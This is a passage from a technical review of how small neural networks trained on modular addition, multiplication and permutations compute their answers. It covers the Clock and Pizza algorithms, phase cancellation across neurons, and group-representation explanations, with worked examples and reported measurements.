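Zhong and colleagues first looked at the logit of the correct answer for every pair (a, b). In the constant-attention network, this logit was roughly the same for all pairs with the same difference a − b but varied across differences, as the Pizza formula predicts. The network with trained attention showed no such pattern.

They then isolated the circles by keeping only some principal components, which are directions along which the embeddings vary strongly. In these networks, two components together usually contain one circle. With two components, the constant-attention network had an accuracy of 32.8%, which fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With six components, or three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, and the network with trained attention reached 100%. The paper also reports 99.7% for the three main circles of the constant-attention network,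 the same figure it gives for removing only the companions. It doesn't explain the difference from 91.4%, which may come from other parts of the embedding that isolation discards.

With one circle isolated, they compared all 59³ = 205,379 logits of the constant-attention network with the two formulas:

| Frequency | Variance explained by the Clock formula | Variance explained by the Pizza formula |
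|---|---|---|
| 17 | 75.4% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 75.6% | 99.2% |
| 44 | 75.4% | 99.3% |

The two formulas overlap, so the Clock formula's 75% need not mean that the network is partly a Clock. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial logits from each formula and found that either formula explained 81% of the variance of the other's. The Clock formula would therefore explain about 81% of the variance even for a pure Pizza. The evidence for the Pizza is the 99%, which a Clock would not produce.

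### Two measures and an attention dial

To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how the logit for an answer c responds to changes in the embeddings of the inputs a and b. The gradient of the logit with respect to an embedding lists how quickly the logit changes as each value in the embedding changes. The cosine similarity of the two gradients is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Gradient symmetricity is the average of this similarity over many triples (a, b, c), which Zhong and colleagues estimated from a sample of 100.

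If a network receives only the sum of the two embeddings, its gradients with respect to each are identical, so their similarity is 1. For a pure Clock with one frequency, the gradients point in the directions w(c − b) and w(c − a), so their similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to 0 over all pairs. The constant-attention network scored 99.37% and the one with trained attention 33.36%. The constant-attention score follows almost entirely from the design, which adds the embeddings whatever the network learns. The trained-attention score is well above the 0 expected of a pure Clock, so the network thought to be a Clock may also do some plain adding.

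Distance irrelevance measures whether the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. Write L for that logit. Then

q = (average over d of the standard deviation of L among pairs with a − b = d) / (standard deviation of L over all pairs)

In a pure Pizza, all pairs with the same difference have the same L, so q is 0. If the difference doesn't matter, q is close to 1. The constant-attention network had a q of 0.17 and the one with trained attention had 0.85. Zhong and colleagues use q as the deciding measure for the Pizza, with a threshold of 0.6 in their main experiments. It is less useful for identifying a Clock, because a perfect Clock gives every pair the same L, so q would be 0 divided by 0. A measured value such as 0.85 therefore reflects the network's deviations from the formula.

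They also used a parameter α, the attention rate, to vary the network between the two designs. Each attention weight M is replaced by αM + (1 − α), so α = 0 makes all weights constant and α = 1 keeps ordinary attention. In networks of width 128 (the length of the embedding), raising α moved the results from Pizza values to Clock values, with a fairly sharp transition. Wider networks changed at a higher α. They attribute this to the hidden layer gaining capacity with width, while a head still applies only a single number to each input.

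Ordinary attention (α = 1) does not guarantee a Clock. After several attempts, training at width 1,024 produced a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, so it is a Pizza by both measures. A Pizza-like pattern also appeared early in the training of a network with ordinary attention, then gradually dissolved. Networks near the boundary between the two may be hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

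These maps cover only networks whose embeddings form clean circles. Such embeddings appeared in 34% of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. In others, the embeddings formed lines or looping curves in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for later study.

### Does the Clock occur in trained networks?

In 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that constant and trained attention lead to the same circuit. They start from what they call a simple neuron, whose preactivation is one wave in a plus one wave in b at the same frequency:

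cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

The phases φ and ψ say where each wave peaks. Their theorem concerns all first-layer neurons of one frequency together. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the usual formula for the cosine of a sum turns the preactivation into

(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) cos φ − (sin(wa) + sin(wb)) sin φ

Every neuron is then a mixture of the same two numbers, which are twice the coordinates of the midpoint in the Pizza. Over all input pairs, these points fill a disc. If the phases differ, the neurons are mixtures of four numbers, cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). These record the two positions separately, and the resulting points form a torus, the surface of a ring. The preactivations do not form a circle of points at the angle w(a + b) in either case, although Zhong and colleagues had attributed that circle to the Clock at this stage. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that this Clock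 is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

The theorem alone can't establish that, because it assumes simple neurons. A sum of a wave in a and a wave in b contains no product of the two, so this assumption already excludes the Clock. The argument therefore depends on whether real first-layer neurons have this form. McCracken and colleagues, a group with largely the same members, had fitted such waves to the preactivations of Clock, Pizza and plain networks over a wide range of training settings. The fits were very good in the first layer in all three, and in many networks, replacing the neurons with the fitted waves did not reduce accuracy.

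Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded two of the networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one of each type. In both, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in a group of preactivations with the same frequency. This would not by itself rule out a Clock, since a circle also needs only two dimensions. But in both networks the points fill a disc, and both respond most strongly when a is close to b, a pattern that was supposed to identify the Pizza.

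In a larger comparison, they trained four designs, with 703 networks of each according to the paper's appendix: constant attention, trained attention, a plain network that adds the embeddings, and a plain network that places them side by side in one longer list. For every neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activates it most, which lies on the diagonal a = b if the two phases agree. They compared the distributions of these pairs using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is 0 when two distributions match. The distance between constant and trained attention was 0.034. The adding network was 0.10 from constant attention and 0.12 from trained attention, and the side-by-side network was 0.20 and 0.17 from them, respectively. Even 0.034 was statistically significant, so the two attention designs are similar but not identical.

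They then used a method from topology on 100 networks of each design and depth to count the independent loops in the shapes formed by the neurons. A disc has none, a circle has one and a torus has two. The first layer usually formed a disc in both attention designs and in the adding network, and a torus in the side-by-side network. Later layers moved towards a circle in all four designs.

### What remains of the distinction

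The disc is hard to reconcile with the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it, in which attention finishes adding the angles before the hidden layer. It fits better with the network of Nanda and colleagues, where the hidden layer did most of the multiplying, because that layer can take a disc as input and output a circle.

Attention still contributes some multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that in networks with trained attention, some first-layer neurons combine the simple waves with a second term that depends on the sum a + b, and they describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a conference abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, places Pizza neurons in the first layer of both designs and Clock-like interactions in the later layers and logits of both, which is less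 sweeping than the claim that the Clock does not occur.

The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured at the output also remain. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity over all 205,379 triples, the values for the two attention designs overlapped, so neither of the older measures can classify every network. But the distance between the two distributions was 0.77 for gradient symmetricity and 0.21 for distance irrelevance. In their appendix, they conclude that the designs are "very close to each other under all metrics". This does not fit the 0.77, which they label a very strong difference.

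The evidence therefore suggests that the two designs differ in degree. Both begin mainly by adding points on a circle, and both produce logits that peak at a + b. They differ in how much of the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| remains in the logits. Trained attention can weaken this factor by adding some products and by moving the two phases apart, and companion circles can weaken it independently of attention. "Pizza" is a good name for the averaging step and for logits that still contain the factor, but the type of attention does not determine which circuit a network has.

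Later papers have kept the older distinction without settling the dispute. Nguyen presents the Clock and the Pizza as two algorithms for the same task. Sager and colleagues used distance irrelevance to look for Pizzas in networks trained on addition modulo 31 with many different learning rules. Every network they checked scored above 0.97, and they concluded that none was a Pizza. However, their networks receive the two inputs side by side. Zhong and colleagues had already found very high distance irrelevance in networks of that kind, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that such networks contain a torus instead of a disc. Both accounts therefore predict the result.

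## How ordinary neurons add up to the right answer

The hidden layer did most of the multiplying in Nanda and colleagues' transformer and all of the angle doubling in the Pizza algorithm. The mechanism is easiest to see in a network without attention, where each hidden neuron adds a weight for a to a weight for b, applies its nonlinear function to the sum, and raises or lowers each logit in proportion to the result.

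### A neuron with one frequency

He and colleagues trained networks of this kind, with 512 ReLU neurons, on the whole table for addition modulo 23. After training, each neuron had a single main frequency k. With w = 2πk/p, its weights were close to

input weight for the number j: cos(wj + φ)

output weight for the answer c: cos(wc + 2φ)

apart from constant factors. The phase φ differed from neuron to neuron, but the output phase was always twice the input phase. The neurons together covered all 11 frequencies, and within each frequency the phases were spread around the whole circle.

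For a pair (a, b), the preactivation of such a neuron is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

Because its activation is never negative, the neuron always gives the largest boost to the answer whose angle wc is closest to −2φ, and the inputs determine only the size of the boost. The second cosine on the right is near 1 or −1 when w(a + b) is close to −2φ, so the neuron tends to respond most strongly to pairs whose sum is that answer. This is why the output phase has to be 2φ.

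A single neuron can't reliably identify the correct answer, because its response also depends on a − b and it always favors the same answers. The network gets the correct answer only by summing over many neurons, which He and colleagues describe as a majority vote.

### Cancelling the noise

The algebra is simplest if the neurons square their preactivations instead of applying ReLU. Squaring the expression above and multiplying it by the output weight gives one neuron's contribution to the logit of c:

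cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets is the useful one, and the only one without φ. When we add up neurons with evenly spread phases, the other two terms cancel, just as arrows pointing evenly in all directions sum to zero.

With squared activations, three neurons per frequency are enough. Take 3 + 6 modulo 7 at frequency 1, with phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

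| Phase φ | Preactivation | Squared | Answer the neuron raises most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.277 | 0.077 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.440 | 0.194 | 2 |
| 240° | −0.163 | 0.026 | 5 |

These neurons' output weights for the answer 2 are −0.223, 0.956 and −0.733, so its logit is −0.017 + 0.185 − 0.019 = 0.149. The same calculation for any other answer c gives 0.149 · cos(w(2 − c)), so the three neurons, whose preferences are fixed, together produce a wave that peaks at the right answer.

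### False peaks at 2a and 2b

The factor cos²(w(a − b)/2) remains. It is the square of the factor that weakens the Pizza, and multiplying it out shows what it does. Apart from a constant, the logit at one frequency becomes

cos(w(a + b − c)) + ½[cos(w(2a − c)) + cos(w(2b − c))]

There are now three waves, and two of them peak at wrong answers, 2a and 2b. Summed over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, each cosine gives (p − 1)/2 at its peak and −½ everywhere else. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the false peaks are at 6 (twice 3) and 5 (the remainder of twice 6):

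| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.62 | 0.78 | 2.5 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.09 | 1.01 | −0.17 | 0.75 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.02 | −1.46 | 0.48 | −1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.06 | −0.36 | −0.70 | −1 |

For any odd modulus p, the right answer gets p/2 − 1, the false peaks get p/4 − 1 and all other answers get −1. If a = b, the three peaks coincide and the right answer gets p − 1.

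He and colleagues proved this formula and call it a flawed indicator function, because a perfect one would be 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others. Their version, Proposition 4.2, multiplies the values above by half the number of neurons per frequency and by a constant for the size of the weights. It agrees with the calculation here, although two of its conditions contain small errors. One requires the exponential of a sum to be 0, which is impossible, whereas the proof uses a sum of exponentials. The other squares the size of the output weights instead of the size of the input weights.

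For 128 neurons with weights of size 1 and modulus 23, the formula predicts a margin of about 33 and therefore a loss of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. He and colleagues built such a network by hand and measured a loss of 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Limiting the 128 neurons to eight frequencies raised the loss to 3 × 10⁻⁸, and limiting them to one raised it to 1.64. Crowding the phases into a fifth of the circle raised the loss to 4.82, which is worse than the 3.14 from giving all 23 answers equal probability.

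The false peaks arise because each neuron uses the same phase for both inputs. A network that receives a and b side by side can give them separate phases, φ₁ and φ₂, with the output phase φ₁ + φ₂. The wave that peaks at 2a then has a leftover phase of φ₁ − φ₂, so it also cancels when the phases are spread out. In the example, the right answer would get 3 and every other answer −0.5, as in the ideal Clock.

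### From squares to ReLU

Real networks mostly use ReLU, which can be written as ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. If two neurons have phases half a turn apart, their preactivations are equal and opposite. Their output weights are identical, because the output phase is twice the input phase and so differs by a full turn. When the two outputs are added, the x/2 parts cancel and the |x|/2 parts add up. The absolute value, like the square, is an even function, meaning that it is the same for x and −x.

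He and colleagues tested this by replacing ReLU in their trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x², x⁴, x⁸ and the exponential function, which all have an even part. With x and x³, which have no even part, it fell to 4.1% and 3.6%, close to the 4.3% expected from guessing.

Yip and colleagues found a way to calculate what the ReLU neurons produce together. They studied constant-attention transformers with the modulus 59. If there were infinitely many neurons at one frequency, with every phase equally common, their sum would be an integral. Apart from the Pizza's factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, it is

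∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

with φ running over a full turn. To see why, substitute u = w(a + b)/2 + φ. The function ReLU(cos u) is a wave with its lower half cut off, and it can be written as a sum of waves:

0.318 + 0.5 cos u + 0.212 cos 2u − 0.042 cos 4u + …

The output weights vary with 2φ, so the integral keeps only the cos 2u term. This is the angle doubling that the Pizza algorithm requires. Reversing the sign inside ReLU shifts u by half a turn and leaves cos 2u unchanged, so the result does not depend on which side of the centre the midpoint is on.

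A trained network has a finite number of neurons, so it can only approximate the integral. Yip and colleagues compare this to numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase determines where the curve is sampled, and the size of its weights determines the rectangle's width.

### How good is the approximation?

In their main network, Yip and colleagues compared the rectangles with the exact integral for every input and found average errors of 3 to 5% at the four key frequencies, 12, 18, 21 and 22. They also derived an upper limit on the error from the weights alone. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so within a rectangle the curve can differ from the sampled height by at most twice the distance from the sampling point. They added up these maximum differences over all neurons, along with a term for output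 phases that aren't exactly 2φ, and got limits of 48 to 70%.

A limit below 100% shows that the integral explains some of the layer's behaviour on all inputs. But the limit is much too loose to prove that the network adds correctly, because the wave at one frequency differs by only 0.6% between neighbouring answers. Yip and colleagues attribute the looseness partly to errors that cancel between neighbouring rectangles, which they could not calculate efficiently.

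The phases are also less evenly spaced than "uniform" suggests. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases averaged 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Gaps between points placed at random around a circle would also have a standard deviation about equal to their average, so the network seems to rely more on having many neurons (over 100 at this frequency) than on even spacing.

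Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. The doubling rule held closely at all key frequencies in 78 of those 100, and 54 passed a test for evenly spread phases. In 82% of the 358 combinations of network and key frequency they checked, every measured error was below 10%. The account fits most of these networks well, but not all.

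The same analysis explains how the companion waves repair the Pizza. In about 84% of neurons, the second-strongest wave in the input weights is at twice the main frequency, usually with the phase 2φ plus half a turn. The straight half of ReLU, x/2, passes this wave on unchanged. Combined with the output weights, it contributes a multiple of

−[cos(w(2a − c)) + cos(w(2b − c))]

These are the two waves behind the false peaks, with the opposite sign, so they cancel much of the unevenness that the |x|/2 part leaves in the logits. Yip and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the part of the logits that comes from |x|/2, and the Clock formula explained 85%. For the complete logits, the Pizza formula explained 86% and the Clock formula 98%.

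### Writing the weights by hand

If this account is right, it should be possible to build a working network without any training. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) does this for squared activations. The method gives each neuron a frequency and two random input phases, sets its weights to cosines at that frequency, and makes the output phase the sum of the input phases. The unwanted waves then have random phases, so they tend to cancel, and they cancel better with more neurons. The same method computes a² + b² if the input weights are cos(wa² + φ₁) and cos(wb² + φ₂).

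Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, measured how many neurons the recipe needs for the modulus 97, averaging over 40 random draws of the phases:

| Hidden neurons | Accuracy with squared activations | Accuracy with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 95.6% | 36.5% |
| 128 | 99.97% | 74.8% |
| 256 | 100% | 97.9% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.99% |

Gromov had only experimental evidence that the recipe works with ReLU. Swaroop proved that its accuracy becomes perfect as the number of neurons grows.

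Training does not necessarily find a circuit just because it works. In Gromov's trained networks, however, the output phase was usually close to the sum of the input phases, so the evidence goes beyond roughly periodic weights, which Yip and colleagues object is little more than what Gromov showed. Swaroop found the same rule in ReLU networks, where it held almost exactly for all neurons with clearly periodic weights. Training also improves on random phases. Swaroop's trained networks with 256 ReLU neurons got 99.98% of the held-out pairs right. For squared activations, there is a proof that the weights with the largest margin for their size follow this pattern. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends the proof to sums of more than two numbers.

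Swaroop also found that the input weights of the trained ReLU networks were closer to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, than to cosines. A square wave of frequency k also contains weaker waves at 3k, 5k and so on, so "one frequency per neuron" is an approximation. In hand-built ReLU networks, square input waves worked slightly better than cosines, reaching 98.5% accuracy with 256 neurons.

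The other complication is tanh, an S-shaped activation function with no even part. By the argument above, evenly spread phases should cancel everything such neurons contribute, yet Swaroop's tanh networks reached 99.6% accuracy. In some of their neurons, the output phase was the sum of the input phases, and in others it differed from that sum by half a turn. Swaroop left the explanation to future work.

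### Approximate cosets

The flawed indicator uses every frequency, but networks with trained embeddings use only a handful. McCracken and colleagues propose a description that covers both cases, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that if a modulus is a product of factors with no common divisor except 1, the remainders for the factors determine the remainder for the whole. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A network could add modulo 91 by computing the remainders for 7 and 13 separately, then finding the number that matches both.

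A prime modulus has no such factors, but waves can still group numbers in a similar way. With the modulus 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so a neuron with this frequency responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and so on, which form a coset. With the modulus 67, six steps at frequency 11 cover 66/67 of a turn. The numbers 0, 6, 12 and 18 are now next to each other on the circle instead of at the same point, and the neuron responds to them almost equally. McCracken and colleagues call a run of such neighbours an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one approximate coset, and adding the logits picks out the number that is near the middle of the approximate coset for every frequency.

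They prove that first-layer neurons with single-frequency weights are active only on approximate cosets. The theorem is weaker than it may seem, because the numbers on which any wave is positive form a run of neighbours on its circle. They acknowledge in their appendix that every sinusoidal function satisfies it. Describing neurons in terms of approximate cosets is useful for comparing networks with different frequencies, but supporting that description requires showing that real neurons are waves.

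### Why about log n frequencies are enough

The more substantial result is the bound mentioned with the Clock, by which the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus. Suppose that a network uses m random frequencies for a modulus n, each with a coefficient of 1. According to McCracken and colleagues, its margin exceeds δm with a probability of at least ρ if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

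For an even chance (ρ = ½) of a margin of about 0.16m, this simplifies to m > ln n, so five frequencies would be enough for a modulus of 113, and 14 for a modulus of one million.

The appendix calls the proof's calculation a heuristic. One of its shortcuts is to replace 1 − cos x with x²/2, which is never smaller and can be much larger, so the proof overestimates how far wrong answers fall behind the right one. For a prime modulus, a stricter calculation using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sums of independent random quantities, gives the same condition with (1 − δ)² as the denominator. This raises the number of frequencies required for a modulus of 113 from five to 14, but the number still grows only with the logarithm of n.

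The frequency counts that support the bound covered both prime and composite moduli, from 3 to 4,999 in plain networks and from 7 to 4,013 in transformers. McCracken and colleagues ran the test that replaced neurons with fitted waves on networks with one to four hidden layers, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay and ten random starting points for each. Accuracy stayed at 100% across much of this range, and the fits improved as the networks became wider.

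A separate experiment with 5,000 networks used the modulus 66. Networks of every design tended to use frequencies that share a factor with 66, which give exact cosets. This is some evidence that the resemblance to the Chinese Remainder Theorem is more than a loose analogy. However, the networks also used other frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues saw no meaningful difference between the two kinds of neuron.

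### Single waves before the nonlinearity, products after it

These findings are compatible with the earlier work on the Clock because one study measured neurons before the nonlinear function and the other measured them after it. McCracken and colleagues fitted first-layer preactivations with a wave in a plus a wave in b (degree 1), while Nanda and colleagues needed products of two waves (degree 2) to fit activations. Gromov's formulas show directly how the nonlinear function creates these products. Squaring cos(wa) + cos(wb) produces the term 2 cos(wa) cos(wb), which equals cos(w(a + b)) + cos(w(a − b)). ReLU does the same less cleanly, and this looks like the source of the mixture of plain waves and terms in a + b and a − b in the first neuron that Nanda and colleagues described.

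Depth changes this because later layers receive activations that already contain products. In plain networks, McCracken and colleagues could still replace the neurons in every layer with degree-1 waves and keep the accuracy at 100%. In transformers, this worked only for the first layer, and later layers also needed waves in a + b. The mixture varied with the training settings. In most two-layer transformers, a good share of second-layer neurons needed the a + b term, but in a few, degree-1 waves were the best fit for almost all of them.

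## From addition to any group: multiplication and permutations

The Clock adds two numbers by combining two rotations. Chughtai and colleagues extended this idea to every finite group by replacing the rotations with other matrices, and they argued that trained networks do the same. A small network can use their algorithm to multiply modulo a prime. The algorithm is also one proposed explanation of how networks combine permutations, where the order of the two inputs matters.

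### From angles to matrices

The matrix that rotates the plane through an angle θ is

R(θ) = (cos θ, −sin θ; sin θ, cos θ)

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Multiplying R(wa) by R(wb) gives R(w(a + b)). Written out entry by entry, the first column of this product gives the two trigonometric identities behind the Clock, so the Clock in effect multiplies two matrices.

A representation of a group assigns an invertible matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that ρ(g)ρ(h) = ρ(gh) for all g and h. The matrices are all d × d, where d is the representation's dimension. Some representations split into smaller ones, meaning that in suitable coordinates every matrix has the same arrangement of blocks along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and each block is itself a representation. A representation that doesn't split this way is irreducible.

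For addition modulo 113, the irreducible representations with real entries are the 56 families of rotation matrices, one for each distinct frequency, and the trivial representation, which assigns the number 1 to every element. In other groups, the matrix entries play the role of the waves. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that any list with one weight for each group element is a sum of matrix entries from the irreducible representations, each with its own coefficient. We can therefore ask which representations a network's weights contain, just as we ask which frequencies they contain for addition.

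The character of an element, χ(g), is the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(g). For a rotation through θ, it is 2 cos θ.

### Matrix products and characters

The algorithm has three steps. The network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each candidate answer c the logit

logit(c) = χ(abc⁻¹)

which is the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). As in the Clock, the candidate enters only through fixed output weights, here the entries of ρ(c⁻¹), so the logit is a weighted sum of the d² entries of ρ(ab).

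The right answer always gets the highest logit. In a group with n elements, multiplying n copies of any element g together gives the identity, so the nth power of ρ(g) is the identity matrix. An eigenvalue of a matrix is a factor by which it scales some vector without changing it otherwise. Each of the d eigenvalues of ρ(g) is therefore a complex number whose nth power is 1, so it has absolute value 1. The character is the sum of the eigenvalues, so it is at most d, and it reaches d only if every eigenvalue is 1. Because a power of ρ(g) is the identity matrix, this happens only if ρ(g) is itself the identity matrix. When c = ab, abc⁻¹ is the identity, so its character is d, which no other candidate can exceed.

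Other candidates may tie with the right answer, though, because a representation can assign the identity matrix to several elements. A faithful representation gives every element a different matrix, which rules out ties. A network can also avoid ties by summing the characters of several unfaithful representations, as long as no wrong answer ties on all of them.

The Clock is the special case in which ρ(a) is R(wa), the rotation by angle wa. The inverse of c under addition is −c, so the logit is the character of R(w(a + b − c)), which equals 2 cos(w(a + b − c)). The sum over key frequencies is a sum over representations.

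### Multiplying by adding logarithms

The nonzero numbers modulo a prime p form a group under multiplication. It is cyclic, so the powers of a suitable number, called a generator, reach every element. The exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 give

| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm to base 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

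Multiplying 2 by 4 modulo 7 amounts to adding their logarithms, which are also 2 and 4. The sum is 6, which is 0 modulo 6, and the number with logarithm 0 is 1. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 8 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7. A Clock can therefore multiply if its embedding places each number at the angle of its logarithm, on a circle with p − 1 positions instead of p.

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 97 and applied the Fourier transform to its weights with the numbers in their usual order. Every frequency appeared with about the same strength, and the cosine parts were larger than the sine parts. They did not try to write the algorithm in closed form. Nguyen (2026) argued that the spectrum was flat because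 of the ordering, and that sorting the numbers by discrete logarithm first makes it sparse.

The case p = 7 shows how strong this effect is. The waves cos(2πℓ/6) and sin(2πℓ/6), where ℓ is a number's logarithm, can each be written as a list over the numbers 0 to 6 in the usual order, with the value 0 at the number 0. If we apply the ordinary Fourier transform to both lists and add up the squares of all the cosine and sine sums at each frequency, the total is 7 at each of the frequencies 1, 2 and 3. The same thing happens for every prime, by a classical result on Gauss sums. A network could therefore use a single frequency in the logarithms, with its cosine and sine equally strong, and still have a perfectly flat spectrum in the usual order.

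The number 0 may account for part of the cosine bias. Furuta and colleagues included it among the inputs, and its embedding probably stands out because 0 behaves unlike any other number in a multiplication table. A list whose only nonzero entry is at the position for 0 has equal cosine sums at every frequency, and its sine sums are all zero.

### What the reordered weights contain

Nguyen's main network trained on 3,763 of the 12,544 pairs of numbers from 1 to 112 and reached 100% accuracy on the rest. Nguyen compared the frequencies in the embedding when the numbers were in their usual order and when they were ordered by their logarithms to base 3. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 if one dominates, was 0.071 in the usual order and 0.579 in the logarithmic order. The only frequencies that stood out were 2, 8, 47 and 56, all in the logarithmic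 order. The order made an even bigger difference for the neurons. In 496 of the 512, more than 85% of the variation over input pairs was at one frequency of the logarithms, while no neuron met this standard in the usual order.

The four frequencies separate the numbers differently because 112, unlike 113, has many factors. Frequency 56 has only two positions on its circle, one for the squares modulo 113 and one for the non-squares. Frequencies 2, 8 and 56 are even, so each puts c and 113 − c, whose logarithms differ by 56, at the same position. Only frequency 47, which has no factor in common with 112, gives each of the 112 numbers its own position, which makes it the only faithful representation of the four. If all four had a coefficient of 1, the margin would be 0.87.

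Nguyen's evidence comes from the contents of the embedding and the neurons. The paper derives the logit formula from the Clock's identities but reports no ablations, the tests that made the case for addition so strong. In follow-up experiments, Nguyen found sparse spectra for ten primes between 59 and 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. Nguyen calls the mechanism universal, but for 113, about 80% of random starting points led to the circuit, and the other runs are unexplained.

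Two earlier papers support the same reading. In one, *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), Doshi, He and colleagues replaced each number with its logarithm in Gromov's recipe for addition, which gave them hand-written weights for multiplication. They also trained networks on multiplication modulo 97 and found that the weights became periodic once reordered by logarithm. Nguyen nevertheless lists their paper among those that used the ordinary transform.

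In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic modulo 61 by arranging the dot products between the first-layer weights of every pair of input symbols in a matrix. For addition, large blocks of this matrix were circulant, meaning that each row repeats the row above it, shifted by one place. For multiplication, the pattern appeared only after they reordered the rows and columns by discrete logarithm. They found these patterns in both neural networks and kernel machines.

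Mallinar and colleagues then tested whether the pattern helps. Before training, they transformed the inputs with a random circulant matrix, which they ordered by logarithm for multiplication. With 17.5% of the table, networks given these inputs reached perfect accuracy within several hundred passes through the training data, while networks given ordinary inputs had not reached it after 3,000. This shows that a network can learn multiplication much more easily when its inputs reflect logarithms, though it doesn't prove that a trained transformer uses them.

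Furuta and colleagues took a transformer trained on addition, froze everything except the embedding and the final output weights, and retrained those two parts on multiplication. With a small training set, this was faster than starting from scratch. Freezing the embedding from addition instead hindered training. One would expect both results if the middle of the network combines angles in both tasks and only the lookup tables differ. But the method is not very reliable, because a frozen transformer trained on subtraction had trouble relearning subtraction itself.

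Zero is a special case because it has no inverse, so it does not belong to the group, and it is not a power of any generator, so it has no logarithm. Nguyen left it out of the data. Mallinar and colleagues kept its row and column in place, since the entries were all 0. The hand-written network of Doshi and colleagues has a separate neuron for zero, which responds only if at least one input is 0 and raises only the output for 0. In a full table modulo 113, 225 of the 12,769 pairs contain a zero, and a network trained on all of them would need a similar mechanism in addition to the Clock.

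### Scoring permutations by their fixed points

Sorting by logarithm works because logarithms turn multiplication modulo a prime into addition. Permutations of five objects don't reduce to addition, because the order of the inputs matters. Their representations therefore have to include matrices whose product depends on their order.

The most familiar such matrices are the permutation matrices, which are 5 × 5 grids of zeros with a single 1 in every row and column. Multiplying a list of five numbers by one of these matrices rearranges the list. A 1 on the diagonal means that an object stays where it is, so the character is the number of fixed points. This representation is reducible, because every rearrangement leaves the list (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. Splitting off this direction leaves a four-dimensional irreducible representation, called the standard representation, whose character is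 the number of fixed points minus one. This character is 4 for the identity and at most 2 for any other permutation, since moving at least two objects leaves at most three fixed.

The resulting logit for c depends on how many places the rows written for ab and c agree in, because each agreement gives the permutation abc⁻¹ one fixed point. If the right answer is (2 3 1 4 5), the candidate (3 2 1 4 5) agrees with it in the last three places and scores 2, one less than the number of matches.

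The sign representation is simpler still. It assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to those made of an odd number. On its own it gives 60 candidates the same top score, but it is useful in combination with the standard representation:

| How a candidate differs from the right answer | Number of candidates | Standard character | Sign character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 4 | 1 |
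| Two objects swapped | 10 | 2 | −1 |
| Three objects rotated | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Two pairs swapped | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Four objects rotated | 30 | 0 | −1 |
| Five objects rotated | 24 | −1 | 1 |
| Two swapped and three rotated | 20 | −1 | −1 |

With the standard character alone, the highest-scoring wrong candidates are the ten that differ from the correct answer by a swap, and the margin is 2. The sign character lowers the scores of these ten relative to the correct answer. Adding it with a coefficient of at least ½ raises the margin to 3, which is the margin over the candidates that differ by a rotation of three objects.

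### Inside a permutation network

The 120 permutations have seven irreducible representations, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, whose squares add up to 120. A network could use any of them except the trivial one. The main network of Chughtai and colleagues has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and no attention.

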